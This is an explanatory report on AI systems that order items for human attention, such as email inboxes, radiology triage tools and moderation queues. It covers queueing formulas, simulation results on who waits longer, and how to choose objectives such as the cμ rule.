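# AI Systems That Decide What People Look At First: Measuring Harm, Detecting Gaming and Setting Objectives

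## What a prioritizer does and how order can cause harm

A prioritizer is a system whose main output is the order in which people will look at items. An item is anything waiting for a person's attention, such as an email, a support ticket, a hospital scan, a report of abuse, an insurance claim or a security alert. A person still answers the email or reads the scan, but the prioritizer affects how long it waits. Radiologists, content moderators and email users work through lists ordered by software, and Google and Microsoft now use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for some of the sorting.

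Changing the order is often harmless. Someone who gets ten emails a day will probably read all ten, whatever the order. But when items arrive about as fast as people can deal with them, moving one item up makes others wait longer, and some of those may be urgent.

### What counts as a prioritizer

A spam filter differs from a prioritizer because it removes mail from the inbox. Google made this distinction when it launched Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that sorts mail by importance. In *Email overload?*, Aberdeen (2010) credited Gmail's spam folder with catching junk and presented Priority Inbox as a way to cope with the volume of other mail.

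A classifier, as the term is used here, makes a decision. Suppose a bank's model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.8. If the bank's software blocks every payment above 0.7, the model is working as a classifier. If the score only moves the payment up an investigator's list, the model is working as a prioritizer, and the investigator still decides what to do about it.

People expect someone to eventually get to everything in an inbox or on a radiologist's reading list. Social media feeds also rank items, but by design, most users never see most posts.

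These categories overlap. If reviewers never reach the bottom of a queue, its prioritizer is in effect a filter. Some products also combine the two functions. Microsoft tells Outlook users that they can ask Copilot, its AI assistant, to pin their manager's emails, which is ordering, or to "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today", which removes emails from the inbox before anyone has read them.

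### One email on its way to a reader

Suppose a plumber emails someone about a leak in their building and offers to come at four that afternoon if someone will open the door. The email arrives at 9:10 and joins sixty other unread messages. The software gives it a low score because the address is unfamiliar, there is no earlier conversation, and the email contains few of the words that usually appear in mail this person opens. It is placed forty-fifth. The recipient has twenty minutes before a meeting and gets through the first fifteen messages. They open the plumber's email at seven in the evening, three hours after the time the plumber offered.

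The mail servers delivered the plumber's email in about a second. The delay that mattered came entirely from the email's place in the queue and the reader's limited time. The email is a missed urgent item, meaning an urgent item that the prioritizer ranked low (in statistical terms, a false negative).

Whether the prioritizer made things worse depends on the comparison order, which is the order people would otherwise have followed. An item is deprioritized if it waits longer under the prioritizer than under the comparison order, so the same email can be deprioritized relative to one order but not another. Many help desks work first in, first out (FIFO), reviewing items in the order they arrive. Under FIFO, the plumber would have waited behind all sixty older messages and done no better. Inboxes commonly show the newest mail first, and in that order the email would have been at the top at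 9:10, then moved down as the day went on.

The harm from a bad ranking also depends on load, the share of reviewers' capacity that arriving work takes up. A person who could read a hundred emails a day and receives twenty has a light load, so a bad ranking makes their correspondents wait only a few extra minutes. As load nears full capacity, waits rise steeply, and most of the extra waiting falls on the items ranked lowest. If work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, the backlog keeps growing.

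### How Gmail's Priority Inbox learned what mattered

*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes how the system inferred importance from users' actions so that they would not have to label their mail. For each message, it estimated the probability that the user would act on it within a set time after delivery. Actions included opening the message, replying to it and manually correcting its importance marking. If the user had a chance to see a message and did nothing, the system treated that as evidence that the message was unimportant.

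The estimate used many hundreds of features. Some described the relationship between sender and recipient, such as the share of the sender's mail that the recipient reads. Others covered words in the subject line, the recipient's part in the thread, and labels applied by the recipient's filters. A global model learned from everyone's mail, while a personal model learned only how each user differed from the global pattern. The system added the two scores, then used a threshold that varied by user to separate important mail from the rest. It adjusted the threshold when a user kept correcting it in the same direction.

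The window lasted some days, and actions outside it did not count. So if the ranking placed an important message low, and the user found it after the window had closed and sent an apologetic reply, the model learned nothing from that reply.

Judged by users' actions, the system was right about 80% of the time. Its false negative rate, which covers mail that users acted on but the system had marked unimportant, was three to four times its false positive rate. Aberdeen and colleagues attribute this to how they tuned the thresholds. They also argue that it looks worse than it is, because people open plenty of mail that they themselves would call unimportant. That is surely true, but if opening a message doesn't show whether it was important or just interesting, the same data can't show how many of the misses mattered.

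Users' manual corrections reflected their opinions more closely. On 160,000 corrections, the global model alone had an error rate of 45%. Adding personal models reduced it to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. These figures overstate the everyday error rate because people mostly correct mistakes. They also exclude messages that recipients never noticed.

Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, reported that typical Priority Inbox users spent 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without it. People who switch on a sorting feature probably differ from people who don't, so sorting may not explain the whole gap. Aberdeen and colleagues compared Google employees who received similar volumes of mail and found that those with Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail overall and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. This comparison is fairer, though Google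 employees are hardly typical email users. Neither comparison counted messages that people answered too late. The employees with Priority Inbox were also more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, which saves effort but can lead them to remove messages because they were ranked low.

### Inboxes in late 2026

Gmail still uses much of its 2010 design. According to Google's *Importance markers in Gmail*, the service marks mail as important using signals such as whom users write to and which emails they open, answer, star, archive or delete. Users can hover over a marker to see the reason for it, click to correct it, or tell Gmail to stop using their past actions.

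Google announced a newer layer, AI Inbox, on January 8, 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to present a page of suggested to-dos and summarized topics instead of a plain list of messages. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the feature identifies a user's "VIPs" from frequent correspondents, saved contacts and relationships inferred from the text of messages, so that a bill due tomorrow can rise to the top. In May, Google began offering it with draft replies to US subscribers on its Plus and Pro AI plans (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). In October, Google extended it to Workspace, its service for organizations, but still only for English-speaking users in the US (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*).

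AI Inbox depends on Gmail's older system for sorting emails into tabs. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, it uses only emails in the "Primary" tab, so it misses any urgent message that Gmail has wrongly sorted into another tab, such as "Social" or "Promotions". It also does not support attachments, so it presumably misses a due date that appears only in an attached PDF. When a user clicks "Mark all as read" on a summary, the underlying emails are also marked as read in the ordinary inbox, including ones the user never opened.

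Microsoft's Copilot labels mail more than it reorders it. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, Copilot marks each incoming Outlook message as high, normal or low priority based on the people on the thread, their job titles and the content, and it favors mail that calls for action. Users must supply at least one instruction, such as "It's from my manager". High-priority messages get an up arrow and a short explanation. The down arrow for low priority is off by default, so users who keep the default settings are less likely to notice a message wrongly marked low than one wrongly marked high. Users can also sort the whole inbox by priority, in which case Copilot's labels set the order.

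Copilot doesn't score some mail, including meeting invitations, encrypted messages and messages with very little content, which might well include "call me now". Microsoft also promises that "Your emails will never be delayed", because scoring runs in parallel with delivery. This is true of delivery, but a message that arrives on time can still go unread all day.

Microsoft has both added and removed features that prioritize email in Outlook. Outlook's older sorters, Clutter and Focused Inbox, already learned from how people handled their mail, according to Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025). By February 2026, Microsoft had removed a separate priority view from Outlook's phone apps, citing user feedback and costs in a notice that appears in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*. In April, it announced more autonomous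 features for early-access customers, and Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes its Outlook team as saying that Copilot now "triages emails".

Apple's Priority Messages feature puts time-sensitive mail at the top of the inbox. Apple's examples are a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass. Apple also sorts mail into four categories, and says that on its iCloud website, time-sensitive messages from the other three also appear in the main one, Primary. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works only when the software recognizes that a message is time-sensitive. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the unread count on an iPhone's home screen covers only Primary by default, so an email wrongly sorted into another category doesn't change the count. Popular Science's *How to use Apple Intelligence to sort your emails* points out that Apple has said little about how it tunes the sorting.

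### How a low rank does harm

The most obvious harm comes from someone reaching an item late. How much this matters depends on how much harm each extra minute of waiting adds. That is close to zero for a newsletter but high from the first minute for a scan that shows bleeding in the brain. With the plumber's email, waiting does little harm until late in the afternoon. Reading it at 3:30 is about as good as reading it at 9:15, but reading it at 4:30 is nearly useless. A system that ranks only by importance, without accounting for when delay starts to do harm, will handle such items badly.

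Sometimes nobody reaches the item. The backlog may grow faster than people can work through it, or the reader may lose patience and archive the rest unread. Even when the backlog isn't growing, a low-ranked item can keep waiting while people handle higher-ranked ones that arrived after it.

A low rank could also lead reviewers to check an item less carefully. A reviewer may be tired by the eightieth message, and a low position or a "low priority" label may suggest that there is nothing to find. The label could have this effect even when the reviewer opens the item immediately, so measuring delay alone would miss the harm. Only experiments on reviewers can establish how often this happens.

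For some items, attention is a burden rather than a benefit. Tax agencies rank returns to choose which ones to audit, and an honest taxpayer would rather not be chosen, so the harm falls on people whom the system wrongly ranks high. In fraud checks, an honest customer loses nothing by waiting for an investigator if the bank lets the payment through in the meantime, but wants an immediate review if the bank freezes it first. Two people can also want opposite things for the same item. Someone who reports an abusive post wants a moderator to see it soon, and whoever wrote the post would rather the moderator didn't.

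### The score is a stand-in

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Nobody can directly measure what deserves attention first, so a prioritizer's designers have to give it a stand-in. Priority Inbox used the chance that a person would open or answer a message, though its designers conceded that people open a lot of mail that isn't important. Written instructions, as in Outlook, state what someone wants more directly, but "It's from my manager" is still a stand-in for importance, and it does nothing for the plumber. Senders can also tailor their messages to the stand-in. iPhone Life's *How to Get Rid of Mailbox Priority in Mail App on iPhone* already suggests putting "urgent" in the subject line so that the recipient's AI picks up the message.

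Every ranking contains errors, and people notice items ranked too high more easily than items ranked too low. A user who finds a shoe sale at the top of the inbox notices within seconds and can correct it with a click, but nobody corrects the position of the plumber's email in forty-fifth place because nobody is looking there. The system may even treat the user's inaction as confirmation that the low score was right, because it learns from labels that its own ranking influences. Aberdeen and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect in Priority Inbox. Measured accuracy was two or three percentage points higher among active users, which they attributed to the way the feature presented the mail. Finding the errors at the bottom requires someone to read a share of the low-ranked items, which uses up some of the time the prioritizer was supposed to save.

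## How reordering changes waiting times: queueing models and simulations

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how much a prioritizer shortens the wait for some items and lengthens it for others. In the simplest useful model, one reviewer works through a queue, and the prioritizer sorts arriving items into flagged and unflagged classes. The reviewer takes flagged items first and follows the order of arrival within each class. The reviewer always finishes the current item, even if a flagged one arrives in the meantime.

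### The waiting-time formulas

Items arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, λ (lambda). Load, ρ, is that rate multiplied by the average review time. If eight items arrive an hour and each takes six minutes, every hour brings 48 minutes of work, so ρ is 0.8. The part of the load that comes from flagged items is ρ₁. The average waits before a review starts are:

- Flagged items: W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
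- Unflagged items: W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))
- All items under FIFO: W = W₀ / (1 − ρ)

W₀ is the average time a new item waits for the reviewer to finish the current item, counting zero if the reviewer is free. It equals half of λ times the average of the squared review time. Squaring gives long reviews extra weight, because a new item is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one.

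Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, derive the formulas by adding up everything a new item has to wait for. A flagged item waits for the item being processed, which takes W₀ on average, and then for the flagged items already in the queue. The average number of flagged items waiting is their arrival rate times their average wait, and clearing them takes ρ₁W₁ on average. So W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges to the formula above.

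An unflagged item waits for the item in hand (W₀), the flagged items ahead of it (ρ₁W₁) and the unflagged items ahead of it (ρ₂W₂, where ρ₂ is the load from unflagged items). It also waits for every flagged item that arrives later and jumps ahead (ρ₁W₂). Setting W₂ equal to the sum of these four terms and solving gives the second formula.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that unflagged items wait 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as flagged ones. That is 5 times as long when the reviewer is 80% busy and 20 times as long at 95%.

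### A worked example

Suppose eight items arrive an hour and reviews average six minutes, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. A review in progress then has six minutes left on average, no matter how long it has already taken. Since the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, W₀, the average time a new item waits for the current review to finish, is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 minutes. The prioritizer flags 20% of items, so the load from flagged items, ρ₁, is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

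On average, items wait 4.8 / 0.2 = 24 minutes under FIFO. With the prioritizer, flagged items wait an average of 4.8 / 0.84 = 5.7 minutes and unflagged items wait 28.6 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other arrival rates.

| Arrivals per hour | Load | FIFO wait (min) | Flagged wait (min) | Unflagged wait (min) | Extra wait for unflagged items (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
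| 8 | 80% | 24 | 5.7 | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 | 7.0 | 141 | 27 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 594 | 7.4 | 741 | 147 |

An urgent item that the prioritizer misses waits with the unflagged ones. At eight arrivals an hour, it waits about five minutes longer than it would under FIFO. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it waits 27 minutes longer, even though the prioritizer is just as accurate. The average wait for flagged items rises only from 5.7 to 7.0 minutes, so someone who tracked only those items would barely see that the queue had become much more dangerous for the missed ones.

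The extra wait for an unflagged item equals the FIFO wait multiplied by ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁), so it grows with both the share of items flagged and the load. At eight arrivals an hour, if the prioritizer flagged half of the items instead of a fifth, unflagged items would wait 40 minutes, 16 more than under FIFO.

Near full load, a small increase in traffic lengthens waits sharply. *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture (Odoni, 2006), illustrates this with a runway that can handle 48 flights an hour. Raising traffic by 1% from 30 flights an hour lengthens the average wait by 2.9%, while the same increase from 45 flights an hour lengthens it by 18.9%, from 625 to 743 seconds.

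Averages can make a prioritizer look safe for urgent items when it isn't safe for all of them. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) calculates the average wait for patients with a disease as a weighted average of the flagged wait, for patients the AI catches, and the unflagged wait, for those it misses. Suppose the prioritizer in the example catches 90% of urgent items. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average wait for urgent items falls from 114 minutes to about 20, but the 10% it misses wait 141 minutes.

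A prioritizer can shorten the average wait for urgent items with very little accuracy. It only has to flag urgent items more often than it flags items in general. In the example, the prioritizer flags 20% of all items, so catching only 30% of the urgent ones would be enough. A shorter average wait for urgent items is therefore weak evidence that a prioritizer is good at finding them.

### The conservation law

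Reordering can't reduce everyone's wait. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that if you multiply each class's load by its average wait and add up the results, the total is the same for every order in a broad family. For two classes:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = ρW₀ / (1 − ρ)

At eight arrivals an hour, the left side is 0.16 × 5.7 plus 0.64 × 28.6, or about 19.2. Under FIFO, it is 0.8 × 24, which is also 19.2. If flagged and unflagged items take equally long to review on average, the ordinary average wait can't change either, so prioritizing only moves waiting from flagged items to unflagged ones. One item in five waits 5.7 minutes and the other four wait 28.6, for an average of 24 minutes, the same as under FIFO.

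*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a short proof that reordering a queue doesn't change the total waiting time if each item's wait is weighted by its own review time. Suppose a ten-minute item is just ahead of a two-minute item. Swapping them makes the ten-minute item wait two minutes longer and the two-minute item wait ten minutes less. Weighted by review time, the increase is 10 × 2 and the decrease is 2 × 10, so they cancel. Repeated swaps of neighboring items lead from one order to another, and none of them changes the weighted total.

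That swap did reduce the unweighted total, by eight minutes. Taking quick items first shortens the average wait, as in Virtamo's example of letting someone with one page go first at the copying machine. This matters when judging a prioritizer, because one that happened to favor short emails would reduce the average wait even if it could not identify the urgent ones. If urgent items took longer than others to review, a prioritizer that correctly put them first would increase the average wait.

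According to Dijkstra, the law requires that reviewers never sit idle while an item is waiting, that they never interrupt a review, and that the order doesn't affect when items arrive or how long they take to review. He also shows that the law is "not quite correct" with more than one reviewer. Suppose two reviewers receive three items at once, which take one, one and two minutes. Whichever order they use, one item has to wait a minute. Weighted by review time, the total wait is two if the long item waits and one if a short item waits, so the total isn't constant as the law requires.

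The case for a prioritizer rests on shifting delay from items where it does a lot of harm to items where it does little. If all items take the same time to review, reordering has no other benefit for waiting times.

### Several AIs on one reading list

This trade-off is hard to manage in radiology because most triage tools look for a single disease, and a hospital may run several at once. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, count more than 87 such tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers, who work at the FDA, built a simulator called multi-QuCAD to estimate which patients wait less and which wait longer.

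For radiologists who finish their current scan before reading a newly flagged one, multi-QuCAD extends the formula above to any number of classes. The average wait for class k is W₀ / ((1 − aₖ₋₁)(1 − aₖ)), where aₖ is the load from class k and all higher-priority classes, and aₖ₋₁ is the load from the higher-priority classes only. With two classes, this gives W₁ and W₂. The tool can also model radiologists who interrupt a scan to read a newly flagged one, which shortens the wait for flagged patients slightly more and lengthens it for everyone else.

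The main simulations have one radiologist, random arrivals and reads that average 30 minutes. Each setting has 1,000 trials of 10,000 simulated patients. The software puts every patient into two parallel queues, one FIFO and one reordered by the AIs, and compares the waits. Load varies from zero to full, with 80% as the standard setting for tests that vary the AIs' accuracy. Each AI has the average accuracy of the FDA-cleared tools for its kind of disease, catching about 92% to 94% of cases and raising false alarms on 7% to 9% of other scans.

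Three scenarios cover patients with suspected strokes or bleeds in the brain:

- **A blocked artery and a subdural bleed, with an AI for the artery only.** A subdural bleed is blood collecting between the brain and its outer covering. Patients with a blocked artery gain time and patients with a subdural bleed lose it, and both effects grow with load. Each patient with a blocked artery gains more than each patient with a subdural bleed loses, as one would expect when a small flagged group moves ahead of a large unflagged one.
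- **The same two conditions, with an AI for each.** Both groups now gain time. The AI for bleeds has little effect on the time saved for blocked arteries.
- **A subarachnoid bleed as well, with no AI looking for it.** This is bleeding into the space around the brain, and the study ranks it as more urgent than a subdural bleed. Patients with blocked arteries and subdural bleeds gain about as much as before, while those with subarachnoid bleeds are "significantly delayed".

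The two-class formulas give a rough estimate of that delay. With the study's inputs, a load of 80% and a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another, the FIFO wait is 120 minutes. The two AIs together flag about 23% of scans. The average wait falls to a little under 40 minutes for blocked arteries and subdural bleeds, and rises to about 140 minutes for subarachnoid bleeds. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds would wait about 20 minutes longer even if both AIs worked as advertised, because the hospital has no tool that looks for their condition.

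Hospitals can also rank the flagged scans by disease, so that a suspected blocked artery goes ahead of a suspected subdural bleed. In the simulations, this saved a little more time for blocked arteries and a little less for subdural bleeds. It made almost no difference to subarachnoid bleeds, which were mostly behind both groups.

False alarms reduce the benefit of being flagged. Making an AI more sensitive catches more disease at first, but beyond some point most of the extra flagged scans are healthy. When the only AI in use looked for blocked arteries, the time saved for those patients peaked when the AI raised false alarms on about 20% of other scans. At that setting, the average delay to subdural bleeds was under 15 minutes. When the AI flagged more scans than that, the time saved for blocked arteries shrank and the delay to subdural bleeds grew to about 50 minutes. In the earlier single-AI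 model, Thompson and colleagues found that flagging every scan saved no time, because the queue is FIFO when every scan has priority.

Some false alarms help patients by accident. Doctors usually look for subdural and subarachnoid bleeds on the same kind of scan, so an AI looking for subdural bleeds sometimes flags a subarachnoid one by mistake. As that AI became more prone to false alarms, the delay it caused for subarachnoid patients shrank, and eventually they were seen sooner than without the AI, while subdural patients gained less. False alarms from the AI for blocked arteries didn't help subarachnoid patients, because it reads a different kind of scan and its mistakes only put more patients ahead of them. Which patients will wait longer because of false alarms therefore can't be predicted from the false alarm rate alone, since it also depends on which patients share the scanner and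 the queue.

Nobody has confirmed these predictions in a hospital. Mastrianni and colleagues found that the simulations closely matched the formulas, but this shows only that the calculations are right, given the assumptions. A clinical check would need every patient's diagnoses, the time each scan joined the list and the time a radiologist opened it. Some inputs were also guesses. The researchers found no published figures for the mix of scan types, so they assumed 30% of one and 70% of the other. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has listed multi-QuCAD since May 2026 for use by developers and clinicians. According to the catalog, the validated version is the older one, which handles a single AI and a single disease.

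### Average waits and longest waits

An earlier simulation, *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020), shows what averages leave out. It modeled the reading list at a university hospital in Hamburg and simulated about a million X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from 1,408 real examinations and the frequency of each finding from 600 X-rays. An image classifier looked for eight findings and ranked the X-rays by urgency, with pneumothorax (collapsed lung) at the top. The classifier is now old, but the pattern of results depends as much on the queue as on the AI.

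The table gives turnaround times in minutes, from the X-ray to the finished report.

| Order | Collapsed lung: average | Collapsed lung: longest | Normal X-ray: average | Normal X-ray: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI order | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI order, tuned to miss fewer cases | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI order with a cap on waiting | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
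| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

The AI cut the average turnaround for X-rays showing collapsed lungs by more than half, but the longest turnaround rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. At the setting with the shortest average turnaround, the classifier missed 18% of collapsed lungs and sent those X-rays toward the back of the list. With a perfect classifier, the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung would have been little more than five hours, so almost all of the extreme delays came from missed cases.

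When the researchers reduced the classifier's miss rate for collapsed lungs to 5%, the longest turnaround rose to 1,293 minutes instead of falling. Fewer patients were at risk of a very long wait, but the classifier raised many more false alarms, so any case it missed had more X-rays ahead of it. The maximum is also a crude measure, because one patient among tens of thousands sets it. Counting the patients with collapsed lungs who waited more than, say, four hours would have shown more clearly whether the change helped.

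A cap on waiting worked better. Once an X-ray had waited for a set time, the system moved it to the front of the list, however the classifier had labelled it. This simple form of aging cut the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. It helps because it also moves up X-rays that the classifier got wrong.

The cap doesn't fully solve the problem of missed cases, although Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it does. With the cap, the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung was still an hour and a half longer than under FIFO, and for fluid around the lungs it was 1,357 minutes, compared with 932 under FIFO. A much lower cap wouldn't fix this either, because if most X-rays reached it, most would have top priority and the order would be close to FIFO again. The simulated radiologist also emptied the list once a day, so the longest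 waits could be worse in a hospital with a standing backlog.

### Near full capacity and beyond it

Small changes in staffing can matter more than the order in which posts are reviewed. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan the work of its content moderators. In one example, reviewers in Texas handle one queue of posts, reviewers in India and the Philippines handle two others, and managers consider moving one of those two to Texas. The move would raise the Texas reviewers' work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while their available time would stay at 1,660 hours.

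That is about 3% more work, and it raises utilization, the share of reviewers' available time spent on reviews, from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 3 minutes to 22). The one-reviewer formula predicts a jump of the same order, since spare capacity falls from 3.6% to 0.4%. Turnaround is still only minutes because many reviewers share the work, and one of them usually becomes free soon. Facebook obscured some of the paper's numbers to protect company data, so the direction and rough scale of the change are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

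If a prioritizer had been introduced in the same week as this reassignment, people would probably have blamed the prioritizer. A company that hires more reviewers around the time it installs new software can also wrongly credit the software for the shorter waits.

When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, some items wait indefinitely because higher-ranked items keep arriving. This is called starvation. Odoni describes how it works with several priority classes. Counting down from the top, the classes whose combined workload fits within the reviewers' capacity have stable waits. The next class gets whatever capacity is left, and its backlog grows without limit. Classes below that get nothing.

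Suppose a help desk can handle ten tickets an hour and receives three high-priority tickets, eight medium ones and one low one. Staff handle all three high-priority tickets each hour, which leaves time for seven medium ones, so the medium backlog grows by one an hour. Nobody ever opens a low-priority ticket. If handling times are exponentially distributed, as before, high-priority tickets wait about nine minutes, so a manager who looked only at those would think the desk was doing well. Under FIFO, the desk would still be short of staff, but the delay would grow for everyone and be much harder to overlook.

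A queue can also go largely unreviewed when there are enough reviewers overall. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this happens easily under a strict ranking of queues if the reviewers for a low-ranked queue can also work on a higher-ranked one. One alternative is to reserve a share of reviewers' time for lower-ranked work. They compared strictly ranking three groups of queues with giving the middle group 40% of assignments and the other two, which contained most of the valuable work, the remaining 60%. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm for the time spent. With more reviewers, reserving shares did better because work from the lowest-ranked group also got done.

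### What the models assume away

The formulas describe long-run averages under steady conditions. At 95% load, a queue that starts empty needs days of continuous work to approach its long-run average, so a help desk that clears its list every evening would have much shorter waits than the 114 minutes in the example. Real queues also have busy mornings when work arrives faster than staff can handle it, even if the average load over the day is manageable. The formulas can't account for this, but the Hamburg simulation did by reproducing the hospital's pattern of arrivals through the day and night.

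The models also assume that people don't react to the order. Someone who gets no answer to an email may send another, which adds to the load. A worried doctor may phone the radiologist and get a scan read ahead of its turn. If reviewers rush low-ranked items, review times and error rates will depend on the ranking.

The results also depend on using FIFO as the comparison order. Many hospitals already let the ordering doctor mark a scan as urgent, though Baltruschat and colleagues note that these labels are often incomplete or ambiguous. If the prioritizer misses an urgent item that human triage would have caught, the item is delayed far more than the formulas suggest. In the example with 9.5 arrivals an hour, its wait would rise from about 7 minutes to 141, an increase of more than two hours instead of the 27 minutes calculated against FIFO.

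The brain-scan simulations treat the AIs' errors as independent and give all three conditions the same average reading time. They also ignore that some diseases tend to occur together. If the AIs tend to misread the same scans, the simulations will underestimate how many urgent patients get no flag at all.

Facebook's moderators face a harder problem, because nobody knows how much harm a post will do while it waits for review. Makhijani and colleagues explain that the standard theory for ranking items by the harm of delay assumes that this harm is known when an item arrives and rises smoothly. On Facebook, the harm depends on how many people see the post, and views come in bursts. It also depends on how bad the post is, which reviewers learn only when they open it.

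## Choosing an objective when the system controls only delay

Because a prioritizer controls only when someone reaches an item, its objective should reflect how waiting affects each item. Designers often use something easier to estimate instead, such as the probability that an item is bad.

### Probability, severity, cost of delay and the benefit of a prompt look

Suppose a content moderator has two reported posts to review, and each review takes an hour. Post A is 90% likely to break the rules and, if it does, causes 1 unit of harm for every hour it stays up. Post B is only 30% likely to break the rules but, if it does, causes 10 units an hour. The expected harm from delay is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units an hour for A and 0.3 × 10 = 3 units an hour for B.

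If the prioritizer sorts by probability, the moderator reviews A first, and B does an expected 3 units of harm during the hour it waits. If it sorts by cost of delay, the moderator reviews B first, and A does an expected 0.9 units of harm while it waits. Each post also does harm during its own review, but that harm is the same in both orders. Sorting by probability can still look better to a manager who counts removals, because the first hour's review has a 90% chance of ending in a removal, compared with 30% when sorting by cost of delay.

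Severity can mislead too. A third item, C, is a report about an abusive livestream that ended last week and left no recording. It is 95% likely to have broken the rules and did 100 units of harm, but that harm is over. Someone should review it eventually, but a faster review would not reduce the harm. With C in the queue, sorting by probability gives the order C, A, B, so A waits one hour and B waits two, at a cost of 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 units. Sorting by cost of delay gives B, A, C and still costs 0.9.

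A prompt review can also help less than the speed of the harm suggests. If people have already copied a post to a dozen other sites, the harm may be growing quickly, but removing the original will prevent little of it. The useful estimate is how much more harm a review now would prevent than a review later. Sometimes it is better to wait, because it will be clear within an hour whether the item needs a review at all.

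### The cμ rule

Reviews also take different amounts of time. The cμ rule (pronounced "c-mu") ranks items by their cost of delay, c, multiplied by their review rate, μ, which is one divided by the average review time. Suppose item D also costs 0.9 units an hour but takes only six minutes to review, a rate of ten an hour. D scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the rule puts D first. That order costs 0.3 units because B waits six minutes, while the reverse order costs 0.9 because D waits an hour.

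We can show this by swapping two neighboring items, as we did to show that reordering can't reduce everyone's wait. The item that goes second has to wait for the length of the first item's review. Item 1 should therefore go ahead of item 2 if c₁ × (review time of 2) is greater than c₂ × (review time of 1), or equivalently, if c₁μ₁ is greater than c₂μ₂.

The basic rule assumes that each further hour of waiting does as much harm as the last. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1995) covers cases where each hour does more harm than the last, as when a customer doesn't mind waiting until the promised delivery date but minds a great deal afterwards. In its generalized cμ rule, c is the harm from one more hour of waiting, given how long the item has already waited. The reviewer compares the oldest item in each class and takes the one with the highest cμ.

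When each further hour of delay does more harm than the last, tickets gain priority as they wait. This is a form of aging that doesn't require the designer to add a separate bonus for age. Suppose another hour of delay adds 10 units of harm for every hour an urgent ticket has already waited, and 1 unit for every hour a routine ticket has waited. If both take equally long to handle, a routine ticket that has waited eleven hours (11 units) goes ahead of an urgent one that has waited one hour (10 units).

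Van Mieghem proved that the generalized rule gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible total cost as load approaches full capacity, provided that the cost of another hour's delay never falls as an item ages. The rule needs no forecast of arrivals, only review rates, item ages and the cost curves, which are the hardest of these to determine.

*Scheduling Flexible Servers with Convex Delay Costs* (Mandelbaum and Stolyar, 2004) extended the result to reviewers with different skills. When a reviewer becomes free, they multiply the cost of another hour's delay for each item by their speed on that type of item, and take the item with the highest product. This rule works when the pool is near full capacity, if reviewers' skills overlap enough for the whole pool to share the load.

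Van Mieghem also showed that reviewers should use FIFO within a class if each extra hour of delay does more harm than the last and nobody can tell in advance which reviews will be quick. If each extra hour does less harm, as with a post that gets most of its views in the first few hours, the same argument favors the newest item. The plumber's email fits neither pattern, since nearly all the harm comes around four o'clock.

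### Why the rule fails for posts

Makhijani and colleagues at Facebook knew the theory when they built QUEST, their simulator of moderation queues, and explained why they couldn't rely on it. Nobody knows a post's harm in advance, and they point out that the theory also assumes steady arrivals and enough reviewers, neither of which Facebook had. Views also arrive as separate events, so someone has to choose whether to count them over the past five minutes or the past day, and the theory doesn't specify which.

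Van Mieghem's proof allows rates to change over time, which weakens the objection about steady arrivals. The shortage of reviewers is a more serious problem. When moderators can't get through everything, the order also determines which posts they never see, and the harm a post would do in one more hour doesn't reliably predict the harm it will do over its whole life.

QUEST's measure, "review value", resembles the cμ rule. It is the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort the review takes. A simple version uses a post's predicted views, severity and expected review time. Makhijani and colleagues treat the problem as maximizing review value with a fixed number of reviewer hours, and they update a post's predicted views while it waits.

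For reports that needed a very quick response, they tested a different formula:

p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

Here p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the report will lead to an escalation, and commit(t) grows with the time the report has waited. The weight α sets how much waiting time counts. Facebook also had a service-level agreement (SLA) to review everything in the queue within a set time.

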